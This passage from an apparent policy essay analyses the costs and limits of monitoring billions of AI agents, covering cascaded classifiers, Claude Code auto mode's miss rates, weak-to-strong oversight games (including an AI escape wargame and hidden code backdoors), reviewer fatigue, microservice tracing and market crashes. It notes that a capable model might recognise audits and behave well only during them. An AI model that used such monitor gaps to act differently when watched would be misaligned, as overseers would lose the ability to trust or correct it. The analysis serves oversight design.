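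Suppose a second monitor, with the same error rates, re-examines every alarm in the example. If its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's, false alarms drop from 217 million to 217,000 a day, and about 500 reviewers can handle all the remaining alarms. But if it repeats just 10% of the first monitor's false alarms, nearly 22 million remain, and the fleet needs about 45,000 reviewers.

Shared models do have a large advantage because, as with the travel booking form, one repair fixes the same fault in every copy. A failed check is therefore more useful than it appears, even though clean checks on copies provide less assurance than they seem to.

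This helps when the fault shows up early, does limited damage before the repair, and affects copies that somebody can update. A company that runs its own fleet can usually update all its copies. In the open setting, old copies may keep running for months under owners who never hear about the problem. A repair also changes every copy at once, so a bad repair is itself a correlated failure.

### Random audits as a deterrent

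Audits can also prevent harm that they would never have caught, if people behave better because an audit is possible. The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people break a rule when they expect to gain more from it than from their alternatives. For somebody who is indifferent to risk, a random audit deters a violation if

probability of an audit × penalty > gain from the violation

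assuming that the audit would expose it. If cutting a corner saves a company $1,000 and an auditor checks 1% of cases, the penalty has to exceed $100,000. At the 0.014% rate from the sampling example, it has to exceed about $7 million.

Becker noticed that this makes enforcement look very cheap. Catching people costs money, while raising a fine costs almost nothing, so a government could in theory check hardly anyone and impose enormous fines. If that worked, the number of audits would not have to grow as fast as the number of agents.

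Relying on large fines and rare audits has two problems. First, a company can't pay more than it owns. If it has only $50,000, deterring that $1,000 violation takes an audit rate above 2%, however large the fine. Second, Becker cites evidence that offenders respond more to the probability of conviction than to the severity of the punishment, which in his model means they like risk. If careless agent operators are similar, a tiny chance of a ruinous fine will deter them less than the formula suggests.

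Deterrence works more reliably on principals than on agents. A company has money to lose, will still exist next year, and can decide how much to spend on permissions and testing. An agent normally owns nothing, and many copies keep no memory from one task to the next. Fining or deleting one copy would not give the next a reason to behave differently. Developers can penalise violations during training, which may change what a model does, but this alters the model rather than deterring it. A capable model might also learn to recognise audits and behave well only during them.

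Many failures are accidents. The booking agent that bought the wrong ticket gained nothing by guessing, so the threat of a penalty would not have deterred it. Its owner did save something by not building a better form, and a fine can outweigh that saving, but only if the auditor knows who the owner is. If an unidentified agent causes the harm, the chance of a penalty is close to zero even when an auditor checks every action.

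## Can automated monitors do the checking?

The billion-agent fleet in the worked example needs about 452,000 reviewers on duty because its single monitor sends every alarm straight to a person. Companies that monitor AI on a large scale add steps in between. A check that uses little compute runs on everything, a model that uses more compute examines what the first check flags, and people review what remains. Engineers call this a cascade, and it is older than language models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, traces it to a 2001 system for finding objects in images, whose first layer used little compute and quickly rejected the vast majority of negative examples.

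### From 23.7% to about 1%

Anthropic has published the most detailed costs of automated monitoring, for classifiers meant to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These classifiers are models trained to label text as harmful or harmless, using examples based on a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics written in ordinary language. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran one classifier on the user's input and another on the model's answer. In automated tests, the guarded model refused over 95% of attempts to trick it, compared with 14% without classifiers. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of real traffic.

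Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first made the system more expensive. They switched to one classifier that reads the question and answer together, which was harder to fool but cost 50% more. Then they put a smaller model in front of it, at about a third of the price, and ran the larger one only on the 10% or so of traffic that the smaller one flagged. The average cost of a cascade like this is

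c₁ + q × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the cheap check, c₂ is the cost of the expensive one, and q is the share of traffic passed on. With these numbers the cascade costs 43% as much as running the larger model on everything, and the cheap check accounts for 77% of that.

Cunningham and colleagues then cut the compute for the first check to almost nothing by replacing the small model with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the guarded model has already computed while writing its answer. The probe forwarded 5.5% of traffic to the second check, so the total fell to about 5.5% of c₂, another eightfold reduction. *Exstill* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's probe forwards a similar share, about 8%, and that the hardest part was moving from short inputs to long ones. That matters for agents because their records can be very long.

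Anthropic's final system used 3.5% as much compute as the original pair of classifiers. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the overhead at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, which is about 3.5% of the original 23.7%. Tiering explains only part of the saving, because an updated version of the larger classifier had already cut compute to a third by itself. In a month-long trial on real traffic to another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. Testers who spent about 1,700 hours attacking the system found one serious weakness.

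The 1% figure probably wouldn't hold for a fleet of narrow agents. The percentage depends on the price of the guarded model, and Opus 4.0 was expensive. The same classifier would add a much larger percentage to the cost of running a small model that sorts insurance claims. A probe also needs access to the model's internals, which a company renting the model from a supplier usually doesn't have.

### Checking actions instead of text

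Constitutional classifiers look for a few forbidden subjects. A monitor for agents has to judge whether the principal wanted an action, which seems to cost far more. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring that the company expanded after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to increasingly expensive automated investigators, which examine tool calls, available reasoning and the full sequence of activity. The most serious alerts page staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

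OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored work, though this varies widely between workloads. This system is also tiered, so tiers alone do not reduce the overhead to 1%. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced similar monitoring whenever customers use its GPT-6 Astra model with tools, again at "significant compute cost".

The best source on error rates is Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software, and auto mode replaces most of its requests for permission with automated checks. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. Other actions go to a model that gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. If the model flags an action, it checks it again using step-by-step reasoning. The system tells the agent why it blocked an action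 so that the agent can try something safer, and calls a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick check alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4% of them. But the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%, because both stages must flag an action to stop it. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) hasn't agreed to a command that overwrites the code's history. More computing won't necessarily fix this, because the instruction itself is vague.

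### What the tiers would cost a billion agents

Tokens for the example fleet cost $68 billion a year. Suppose the expensive monitor would add 25% to that bill if it checked everything, which is about what Anthropic estimated for using a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to screen a larger one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Suppose also that the cheap check adds 0.5% and passes 5% of actions to the expensive monitor, and that 0.1% of all actions go to a person, as in the earlier example.

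| Tier | Actions checked a day | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap check | 217 billion | $0.34 billion |
| Expensive monitor | 10.9 billion | $0.85 billion |
| Person, at one minute each | 217 million | $25 billion |

Running the expensive monitor on everything would cost $17 billion, so the cascade saves nearly $16 billion, but it misses more harmful actions. If each automated stage catches 95% of the harmful actions that reach it, the two together catch about 90%. They miss about 2,100 harmful actions a day, compared with about 1,100 for the expensive monitor alone.

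People still account for about 95% of the total cost. A one-minute review costs about 32 cents, nearly 400 times as much as the tokens for an average action. Human review would stay below 1% of the token bill only if no more than about 1 action in 37,000 went to a person. Auto mode wrongly blocks about 1 harmless action in 250, so a fleet with its error rate would far exceed that limit if every blocked action went to a reviewer. Sending blocked actions back to the agent avoids most of this cost, at least where the agent can find another way to do the job.

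### A weaker model overseeing a stronger one

The expensive tier is only useful if its model can judge what the agent is doing. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested this by having language models play against each other, with one side as the overseer and the other trying to defeat it. They used four games:

- Mafia, in which five villagers try to identify one hidden killer through discussion
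- Debate, in which two models defend opposite answers and a judge picks one
- Backdoor Code, in which one model hides a fault in a program and another inspects the program
- Wargames, in which one model plays an AI trying to escape from its company, another tries to prevent this, and a third decides what happens

Engels and colleagues gave each model an Elo rating, the system used in chess, for each role in each game. They compared these ratings with the models' general ability, measured by a public ranking based on people's votes between pairs of answers. At a gap of 400 points in general ability, where the stronger model should win about 10 of every 11 comparisons, they estimate that oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is close to the 50% a judge would score by guessing.

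These estimates already allow a trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, with the number of steps chosen to give the best chance of success. A wider capability gap lowers the success rates further.

The percentages don't show how often real monitors would fail, because Engels and colleagues prompted the models to deceive, many of the hidden faults would be obvious to a human programmer, and the models only talked about escaping. It is probably more informative to compare how much each side gains from greater general ability. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the overseer gained more than its opponent. In Backdoor Code, the attacker gained more, but mainly because stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked. Those backdoors were no harder to detect than the working ones from weaker models.

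This is fairly good news for fleets of narrow agents. Many of them run on cheap models, so the monitor can be stronger than the agents it checks, and a cascade keeps the stronger monitor affordable. In the example, doubling the price of the expensive monitor adds only $0.85 billion a year. The problem remains for the most capable agents, such as the coordinator that worried Ngo, because there may be no stronger model to oversee them.

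### Whether a second model helps

Models also share errors outside forecasting, which limits the value of adding a second model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers in two public collections of test results. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection and 60% in the other, at least about double the baseline rates. Models from the same developer agreed more, and so did more accurate models. The two best models available may therefore be less independent than two weaker ones.

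*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 37 models' answers to a test of more than 12,000 questions and found 160 questions that every model got wrong. If the models had picked wrong answers at random, about 23% would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share varied by question from about 23% to 100%. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same answer, but some of the questions were flawed, so agreement among models can be a sign that the answer key is wrong.

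Both papers used exam questions, so they do not directly measure how often two monitors miss the same harmful action. But shared errors would make a second monitor less useful for catching missed harm, much as they do for reducing false alarms. If one monitor misses 10% of the harmful actions in the example, it misses 2,170 a day. A second monitor with the same miss rate would reduce this to 217 if its errors were independent, but only to 1,085 if it missed half of the actions the first one missed.

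Giving the second monitor different information may help more than changing the supplier. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe combined with a separate classifier caught more attacks than two separate classifiers. The probe reads the guarded model's internal activity while the classifier reads the text, and their scores were less correlated even though both were trained on the same examples. Auto mode similarly hides the agent's explanations from the classifier, so that a persuasive excuse can't influence the decision.

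A monitor that sees one agent at a time can also miss harm that is divided among several agents. This is one reason the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control* warns that oversight designed for individual agents may not scale to large populations of interacting agents.

### Tired reviewers

Security operations centres, the teams that watch company networks for intrusions, already employ people to sort alarms. According to a commonly cited statistic, 71% of these workers suffer burnout. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, use this figure to argue that human review of agents will be overwhelmed.

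The figure comes from Tines' *Voice of the SOC Analyst* (2022), an online survey by a company that sells automation to security teams. The survey began in December 2021 and covered 468 full-time analysts at American companies. It found that 47.6% felt very burned out and 23.7% somewhat, yet 69% were very satisfied with their jobs. Only 7.3% named too many alerts as their biggest daily challenge, fewer than named understaffing or manual work. *How to tackle burnout at the source in the security operations center*, by Tines' chief executive (Hinchy, 2024), gives a burnout figure of 63% from a 2023 survey of 900 security professionals. These surveys suggest that burnout is common among security staff, but they are weak evidence that alerts cause it.

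The share of alerts that analysts never address is more relevant, and Palo Alto Networks' *The 2020 State of Security Operations* (2020) reported that it was 28%. This figure is also old and from a security vendor, although the research firm Forrester did the study.

Reviewers can also miss problems they are shown because of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without enough scrutiny. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which it replaced one request partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in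 a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The same data suggest that human review after the classifier might add little. Auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers blocked only 6 of those. Anthropic was testing its own product, and people may be more careful with their own code than in a paid study. Still, the gap is too large for these caveats to reassure anyone who relies on routine human approval.

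People review better when they have something substantial to judge. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. A plan gives the user more to disagree with, so attention can't explain the whole difference. But the difference does suggest that reviewers' time is better spent on a few important decisions than on a long queue of single actions.

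### Is the infrastructure there?

Srikumar, who leads AI safety work at the Partnership on AI, and Nguyen, of the Council on Foreign Relations, argue that regulators assume a monitoring system that is not yet mature. Their example is a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities and check their credit histories. Recording every model call, reasoning step and tool use would be impractically expensive, and the records would be spread across companies that don't share them. Automated checks would add computing costs, and an expert would then have to decide whether a flagged decision was defensible or discriminatory.

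Their point about computing is weaker for text filters, since they cite the fall to about 1%, but OpenAI's estimate of 20%, published a month later, suggests that it still holds for agents. The shortage of expert reviewers looks like the harder problem, because one-minute checks already make up most of the cost in the example and a discrimination case would take much longer to check.

Srikumar and Nguyen recommend matching monitoring to risk. A bank, for example, would record less routine detail, put most of its effort into agents that handle matters like loan compliance, and check agents that summarise meetings more lightly. This could greatly reduce the reviewing work. If only the 0.8% of actions that appear irreversible were checked, with auto mode's false alarm rate, the checks would produce about 7 million false alarms a day across the example fleet and require about 14,500 reviewers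 on duty.

Automated monitors can check only a sample of agents' actions, much as network security teams began recording only a sample of traffic, such as 1 packet in 1,000. Because sampling can easily miss a single disastrous action, it suits only agents that can't do much damage. A company has to assess that from an agent's permissions as well as its job title, because an agent that summarises meetings is not low-risk if it can also email anyone.

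Some people think companies should constrain agents rather than monitor them, using sandboxes (closed environments) and limits on what agents can do. Srikumar and Nguyen reply that constraints alone work only for failures that somebody predicted. This is only partly right, because a bank that gives an agent no access to payments doesn't need to predict how the agent might misuse them. But the bank does need to know in advance which access the job requires, and that can change. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and any task that requires network access breaks the isolation. Its own system uses both approaches, with fixed rules that let most actions through without running the classifier.

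## What do failures of microservices show about tracing faults?

Automated monitors miss some failures, and someone then has to find out where each one began. Engineers have long done this with microservices, which are small programs that call one another over a network and together make up one large application. An online shop might have separate services for its web pages, stock, orders and payments. A big company can run thousands of them. Because each service has a narrow job and one company runs them all, microservices are the closest engineering precedent for a fleet of agents with a single owner.

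Faults in microservices can be very hard to trace. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes how one Google search could involve thousands of machines and many services, built by different teams. An engineer could see that a search was slow without knowing which services it had used, and even the most experienced engineers routinely guessed the wrong cause.

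### Following one request

Google built its tracing system, Dapper, to replace the guessing. When a request arrives, the first service gives it a trace identifier, a random 64-bit number, and every later call for that request carries the same number. Each piece of work is called a "span". The service that does the work records the span's number, the number of the span that called it (its parent), and its start and end times. A background program on each machine sends these records to a central store, typically within 15 seconds. An engineer can then retrieve every span with the same trace identifier and link each to its parent, producing a tree of calls that shows how long each one took.

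Nearly all of Google's programs already used the same few libraries to call each other, so the Dapper team put the tracing code in those libraries. It took fewer than 1,000 lines of C++, and most programmers did not have to do anything to make tracing work.

Here is an invented trace from the online shop, for a customer who waited two seconds to check out.

| Span | Parent | Service | Start (ms) | End (ms) |
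|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Web page | 0 | 2,050 |
| 2 | 1 | Orders | 10 | 2,040 |
| 3 | 2 | Stock | 20 | 60 |
| 4 | 2 | Payments | 70 | 2,030 |

Three of the four services look busy at first because a parent's span includes time spent waiting for its children. Subtracting that waiting time leaves 20 milliseconds for the web page, 30 for orders, 40 for stock and 1,960 for payments, so the delay is in payments.

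A trace can show where a request was delayed without showing why. Suppose a payment that normally takes 60 milliseconds is slow because it waited behind a batch of refunds. The refunds belong to other traces, so the payment's trace has no record of them. Sigelman and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also describe a similar one in services that collect several requests and handle them together, where only one of the requests appears responsible for all the work. They found Dapper good at locating a slowdown but not always sufficient for finding its root cause.

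Tracing every request also slowed responses too much. When Dapper recorded every request in a web search cluster, the average response took 16.3% longer. The team could measure no slowdown when Dapper traced 1 request in 1,024, and the first version used that rate across the company. Google still had more traces than it wanted to store, so the collection system discarded some, using a calculation on the trace identifier. The calculation gives the same result for every span in a trace, so the system always kept or discarded whole traces.

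Sigelman and colleagues report that such sparse sampling rarely hampered the analysis of busy services, because a notable pattern that appeared once would appear thousands of times. If one request in 1,024 is sampled, a fault has to occur about 3,000 times to have a 95% chance of being captured. Services with little traffic could trace every request, and Google was moving to sampling rates that adjusted automatically to traffic.

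### Failures that outlast their cause

Some failures occur without any service being broken, so tracing can't find a faulty one. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) described failures in which a system stays overloaded after the original cause of the overload is gone. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson et al., 2022) summarises the idea with three states. A stable system recovers from a temporary overload by itself. A vulnerable system copes with its normal load, but a temporary overload can push it into the third state, metastable failure, in which it works at full capacity and completes almost nothing useful.

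Retries are the most common mechanism. Suppose a database can answer 300 requests a second and receives 250. If a request gets no answer within one second, the program that sent it tries again, up to three attempts in total. Now suppose the database freezes for two seconds. When it resumes, at least 500 requests are waiting, so it takes more than a second and a half to reach a new one, which by then has timed out and been sent again. Every request now arrives three times, or 750 a second in total, and the queue keeps growing. The database spends all its time on requests that have already timed out, and the outage continues until somebody intervenes.

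Let L be the number of new requests a second, C the number the system can answer, and k the number of attempts per request during a failure. Then the system is

stable if kL < C

vulnerable if L < C < kL

In the example, k is 3, so the database can't catch up until engineers either cut new requests below 100 a second, which means turning away 60% of users, or switch off the retries. To be stable at all times, the database would have to run at no more than a third of its capacity, and most operators won't pay to leave the rest idle.

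Each part of this system behaves sensibly, since retrying is the right response to a single lost message. Huang and colleagues stress that the root cause of a metastable failure is the behaviour of the whole system, not a bug or broken machine. Brooker (2021), an AWS engineer, thought Bronson and colleagues had overstated how new this was, because such problems were already familiar in control engineering and health care.

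Huang and colleagues read hundreds of public incident reports to see how often metastable failures happen. They found 21, a few of them only plausible cases, and added one from Twitter. The failures included at least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in a decade. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. Engineers' mistakes and hidden bugs accounted for about 45% of the triggers, and 45% of the cases had more than one trigger. The outages most commonly lasted 4 to 10 hours, though one lasted three days. In over 55% of cases, engineers recovered by dropping or slowing incoming work. The researchers looked only for metastable failures serious enough for a public report, so the survey can't show what share of ordinary faults are metastable.

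Metastable failures may be predictable in simple systems. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combined queueing theory with simulation to work out when an example service would be vulnerable to them.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

AWS rents computing to other companies, and its failure on 19 and 20 October 2025 disrupted many of them. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives the sequence almost minute by minute. The failure began in DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's address book. A component called the Planner decides which addresses DNS should list for DynamoDB, and three copies of another component, the Enactor, enter them.

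That night one Enactor was running very late with an old plan. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but by the time it wrote to DynamoDB's entry, a second Enactor had applied the newest plan, and the first overwrote it. The second Enactor was deleting very old plans, and it deleted the one that the first had just put in force. This emptied DynamoDB's entry and left the automation unable to fill it again.

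| Time since the trigger | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | DynamoDB's address entry goes blank |
| 50 minutes | Engineers identify DNS as the source |
| 2 h 37 min | Engineers finish restoring the DNS information |
| 4 h 26 min | Engineers slow incoming work and begin restarting the system that manages EC2's servers |
| 5 h 40 min | That system has recovered, but a backlog of network settings remains |
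| 9 h 48 min | Engineers switch off a safety mechanism that is removing healthy capacity |
| 14 h 32 min | The main disruption ends |

Twelve of the outage's fourteen and a half hours came after the repair. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, keeps a lease on each of its physical servers and needs DynamoDB to renew those leases. Many leases ran out while DynamoDB was unreachable. When DynamoDB came back, EC2 tried to renew so many at once that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and it fits the definition of a metastable failure. The engineers had no established procedure for it.

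The failure then spread again. New virtual machines started without working network connections because of the backlog, so automatic health checks failed. In response, the software that shares traffic among machines took some healthy machines out of service. This safety mechanism worked as designed but used bad information, and switching it off fixed the connection errors.

Finding the faulty component took about 6% of the outage, and the engineers spent most of the day dealing with the consequences. A quicker diagnosis would still have helped, because fewer leases would have expired.

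Big outages continued in 2026. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) ranks first a Microsoft failure in November that affected at least hundreds of thousands of users. It attributes the year's major incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems rather than attacks. The AWS case is still especially useful for comparison with agents because AWS has explained how several automated systems, each following its own rules, prolonged the failure.

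### How well software finds the cause

Without automated tools, engineers can take several hours or more to find the root cause of a failure, according to reports cited in *Root Cause Analysis for Microservice System based on Causal Inference* (2024). Researchers have therefore built tests for software that automates the search.

The easier tests use deliberately planted faults. *RCAEval* (Pham, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collects 735 such failures from three demonstration systems with 12 to 64 services. On the largest, a train-ticket booking site, a method that works from traces ranked the faulty service first in 66% of cases. Another method, which combines traces with logs and performance measurements, did so in 10%, so more data did not guarantee a better answer.

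Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) is harder. It has 335 failures from three enterprise systems, with 68 gigabytes of records. A language model gets the records for a half-hour window and has to identify some combination of the faulty component, the reason and the time. It gets full credit only if everything requested is right. The best score in January 2025 was 11.3%.

By September 2026, *EviRCA* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) had raised this to between 40.6% and 43.9%, depending on the model. Earlier methods with the same models reached 15.2% at most. In the new system, ordinary software first looks for anomalies, then gives the language model a short set of evidence cards. When the system failed, it mainly had trouble judging evidence it already had, which searching for more would not have fixed.

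In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) removed a plausible rule from their system's instructions, which was to prefer the component whose trouble started earliest. The share of solved cases on one deployment rose from 14.1% to 24.4%. They suspect that the first anomalies in a window are often left over from the previous fault. The size of the gain is uncertain because this was a single run on 78 cases.

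Local knowledge made a bigger difference. Gopal and Krishnan had a model study failures on a sister deployment, with the correct answers supplied, and write rules for telling similar faults apart. With those rules, the system solved 35.9%. They also report that another system, RCAFlow, scores 34% to 47% on the three parts of OpenRCA with a knowledge base and 10% to 16% without one. A company that wants automated diagnosis will probably need a collection of failures that people have already explained.

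Even these scores may overstate the models' ability. A successor test, OpenRCA 2.0, also checks the steps from cause to symptom. *DataTrace* (2026) notes that, under this test, a large share of correct answers lacked proper grounding in the evidence. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, warn that a method with the best average across several systems may not be the best for any particular one.

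Newer models have improved on a different test, but not dramatically. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) uses 59 incidents. A model scores zero on an attempt if it misses any root cause, and it loses marks for naming things that were not causes. The top score was 47% in May. It had reached 56.2% by late November, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*. Longer investigations were not more accurate, and models that investigated too far tended to list symptoms as causes.

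*ORCA-Bench*, by Gong, Choi and colleagues, gave models live access to the records and source code of a shop with 19 services. The best model found every root cause in 25.3% of incidents of medium difficulty, and in 10% when the only clue was a report such as "users are reporting site issues". Models often blamed the most visible symptom. Several of the researchers work for Traversal, which sells automated diagnosis and benefits if general-purpose models look weak at it. But the low score on vague reports is believable, since most of the other tests give the model the right time window or a list of alerts.

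### What carries over to agents

A company that runs its own fleet can copy most of Dapper. If all its agents run in the same harness, the harness can attach a trace identifier to every hand-off without relying on the model to include it. Speed is less of a constraint than it was for Google, because an agent's step usually takes seconds. Storage for the bare call tree is manageable. At Dapper's average of 426 bytes a span, the billion-agent fleet's 217 billion daily actions would fill about 92 terabytes, though the text that agents read and write would take far more.

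Unfortunately, the fault is often in the text. A Dapper trace of the bad travel booking would show the chatbot calling the booking agent and the booking agent calling the airline, promptly and without errors. To protect private data, Dapper did not record the contents of calls. It could still locate many faults because services have fixed interfaces, and a failing service often produces an error code or a delay. An agent can instead send a fluent but wrong message, and the next agent will act on it.

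The AWS outage included a small case of this. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an account-data system if that system failed to respond. During the outage, the system instead returned invalid data, which did not trigger the bypass, and the site locked out legitimate customers.

The call tree also fits agents less well. Each Dapper span has at most one parent, but an agent may act on a note another agent left in a shared document last week, during a different task. Following calls is then not enough to work out which agents caused an outcome. Recording only a small sample of traces is also riskier with agents, because an agent can change its plan mid-task and a harmful sequence may occur only once.

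Metastable failures are probably worse in fleets of agents than in microservices. A service's retry limit is a number in its code, so engineers can calculate how much load is safe. But an agent that gets no answer may rephrase the request, try another tool or ask a different agent, which may do the same. If each of three agents in a chain tries every request three times, the database at the end receives 27 requests instead of one. Ordinary software in the harness can prevent this by counting attempts and capping the total for each task.

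Wang and colleagues argue that language models struggle with microservice records partly because these are mostly numbers and machine-generated logs. Agents are easier to investigate in this respect because they leave behind plans and messages in ordinary language, which models read much better. However, a plan may not give the real reason for an action.

The most transferable lesson from AWS is that its engineers could intervene as they did because one company ran every part. They slowed incoming work, restarted servers and turned off a safety mechanism, and later they disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until they could fix them. If the retries had come from agents belonging to a thousand firms, each firm would have seen only its own few extra requests and had little reason to stop sending them.

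## What does algorithmic trading show about supervising machines that belong to many firms?

Many firms have used automated systems in financial markets for decades. Thousands of trading programs, owned by competitors, react to one another within thousandths of a second. Most are narrow; a program may do nothing but split large orders into small ones, or buy and resell a single contract. This is a federated setting, so nobody can rewrite or switch off every program. Markets provide unusually good evidence because exchanges record orders and failures are expensive enough to be worth investigating.

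### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen minutes. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin note in *The Flash Crash* (2016) that no news could explain it.

The staffs of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), wrote the official account. *The Flash Crash*, a paper by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length. The account starts with a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, that wanted to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. It set out to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. A program sold the contracts at a rate equal to 9% of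 the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
| 2:41 | The steepest part of the fall begins |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange automatically pauses E-mini trading, with buy orders below 1% of their level that morning |
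| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and prices steady |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities take place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its earlier price |

Shares in the consulting company Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes, and were back at $39.51 a minute later. At one point Apple traded at almost $100,000 a share.

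The selling program followed its owner's instructions. It sold in proportion to volume, which is normally a sensible way to avoid moving the price, since high volume usually means plenty of buyers. But FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in the worst seconds of the crash, about half of the volume came from high-frequency traders quickly reselling contracts to each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster even though few real buyers were left. One of the official report's lessons, reprinted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), is that high volume does not reliably show that a market can absorb more sales.

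Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every completed E-mini trade, including the accounts on both sides. They classified 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders. These 16 made up about 34% of trading volume in the three days before the crash and 29% on the day of the crash. High-frequency traders profit from holding contracts very briefly, and together these accounts never held more than about 4,000, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts they had just bought, while prices fell further.

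Yet the statistical relationship between their trading and price changes was the same as on the previous three days. A monitor that compared these traders with their own past behaviour would probably have raised no alarm. The finding covers the group, so one firm could still have done something unusual, but it suggests that the crash could have happened without any of them malfunctioning.

### Ten years of argument about the cause

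The fall lasted less than five minutes, and the regulators took nearly five months to explain it. They published a preliminary report after 12 days and the full one on 1 October, as SEC (2010) records.

Waddell & Reed disputed the explanation, saying that its contracts were only about 1% of the 5.7 million traded that day, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* adds that firms like Waddell & Reed may make dozens or hundreds of similar trades a year without trouble.

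In April 2015 the CFTC charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the E-mini and contributing to the conditions that led to the crash (CFTC, 2015). It accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them, so that other traders misjudge supply or demand. His program kept four to six very large sell orders a few price steps away from the market and moved them whenever the price moved.

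Sarao admitted the allegations in 2016, and a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. The court found that on the day of the crash, his program's orders made up 20–29% of all sell orders for the E-mini, and that the program changed them more than 81,000 times (CFTC, *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay*, 2016). In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention (Bloomberg News, *Trader Blamed for 2010 Flash Crash Gets No Jail for Spoofing*, 2020).

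It is still doubtful that he caused the crash. His program cancelled its orders at 2:40, about a minute before the steepest fall. Aldrich and colleagues reconstructed the visible E-mini orders to the millisecond and found that orders as far from the current price as his had little or no relationship with later price changes. They thought the crash would probably have happened without him, and that the fund's sale, made when traders were already nervous, was enough to explain it.

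They could not rule him out, though, because some trading programs might have treated his distant orders as a warning and withdrawn. To check this, a researcher would need to know how those programs worked, which is secret, or rerun the day without Sarao, which is impossible. Even very detailed records of what every trader did could not show what they would have done without his orders.

The court could punish Sarao without settling whether he caused the crash, because spoofing is illegal even if no crash follows. This is a useful precedent for attribution, since it is much easier to prove that somebody broke a rule of conduct than that their conduct caused a particular disaster. But somebody has to write the rule first, and no such rule prohibited a clumsy sale like Waddell & Reed's.

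### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, lost over $460 million on 1 August 2012 after a technician forgot to update one of eight servers. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) reconstructs the failure.

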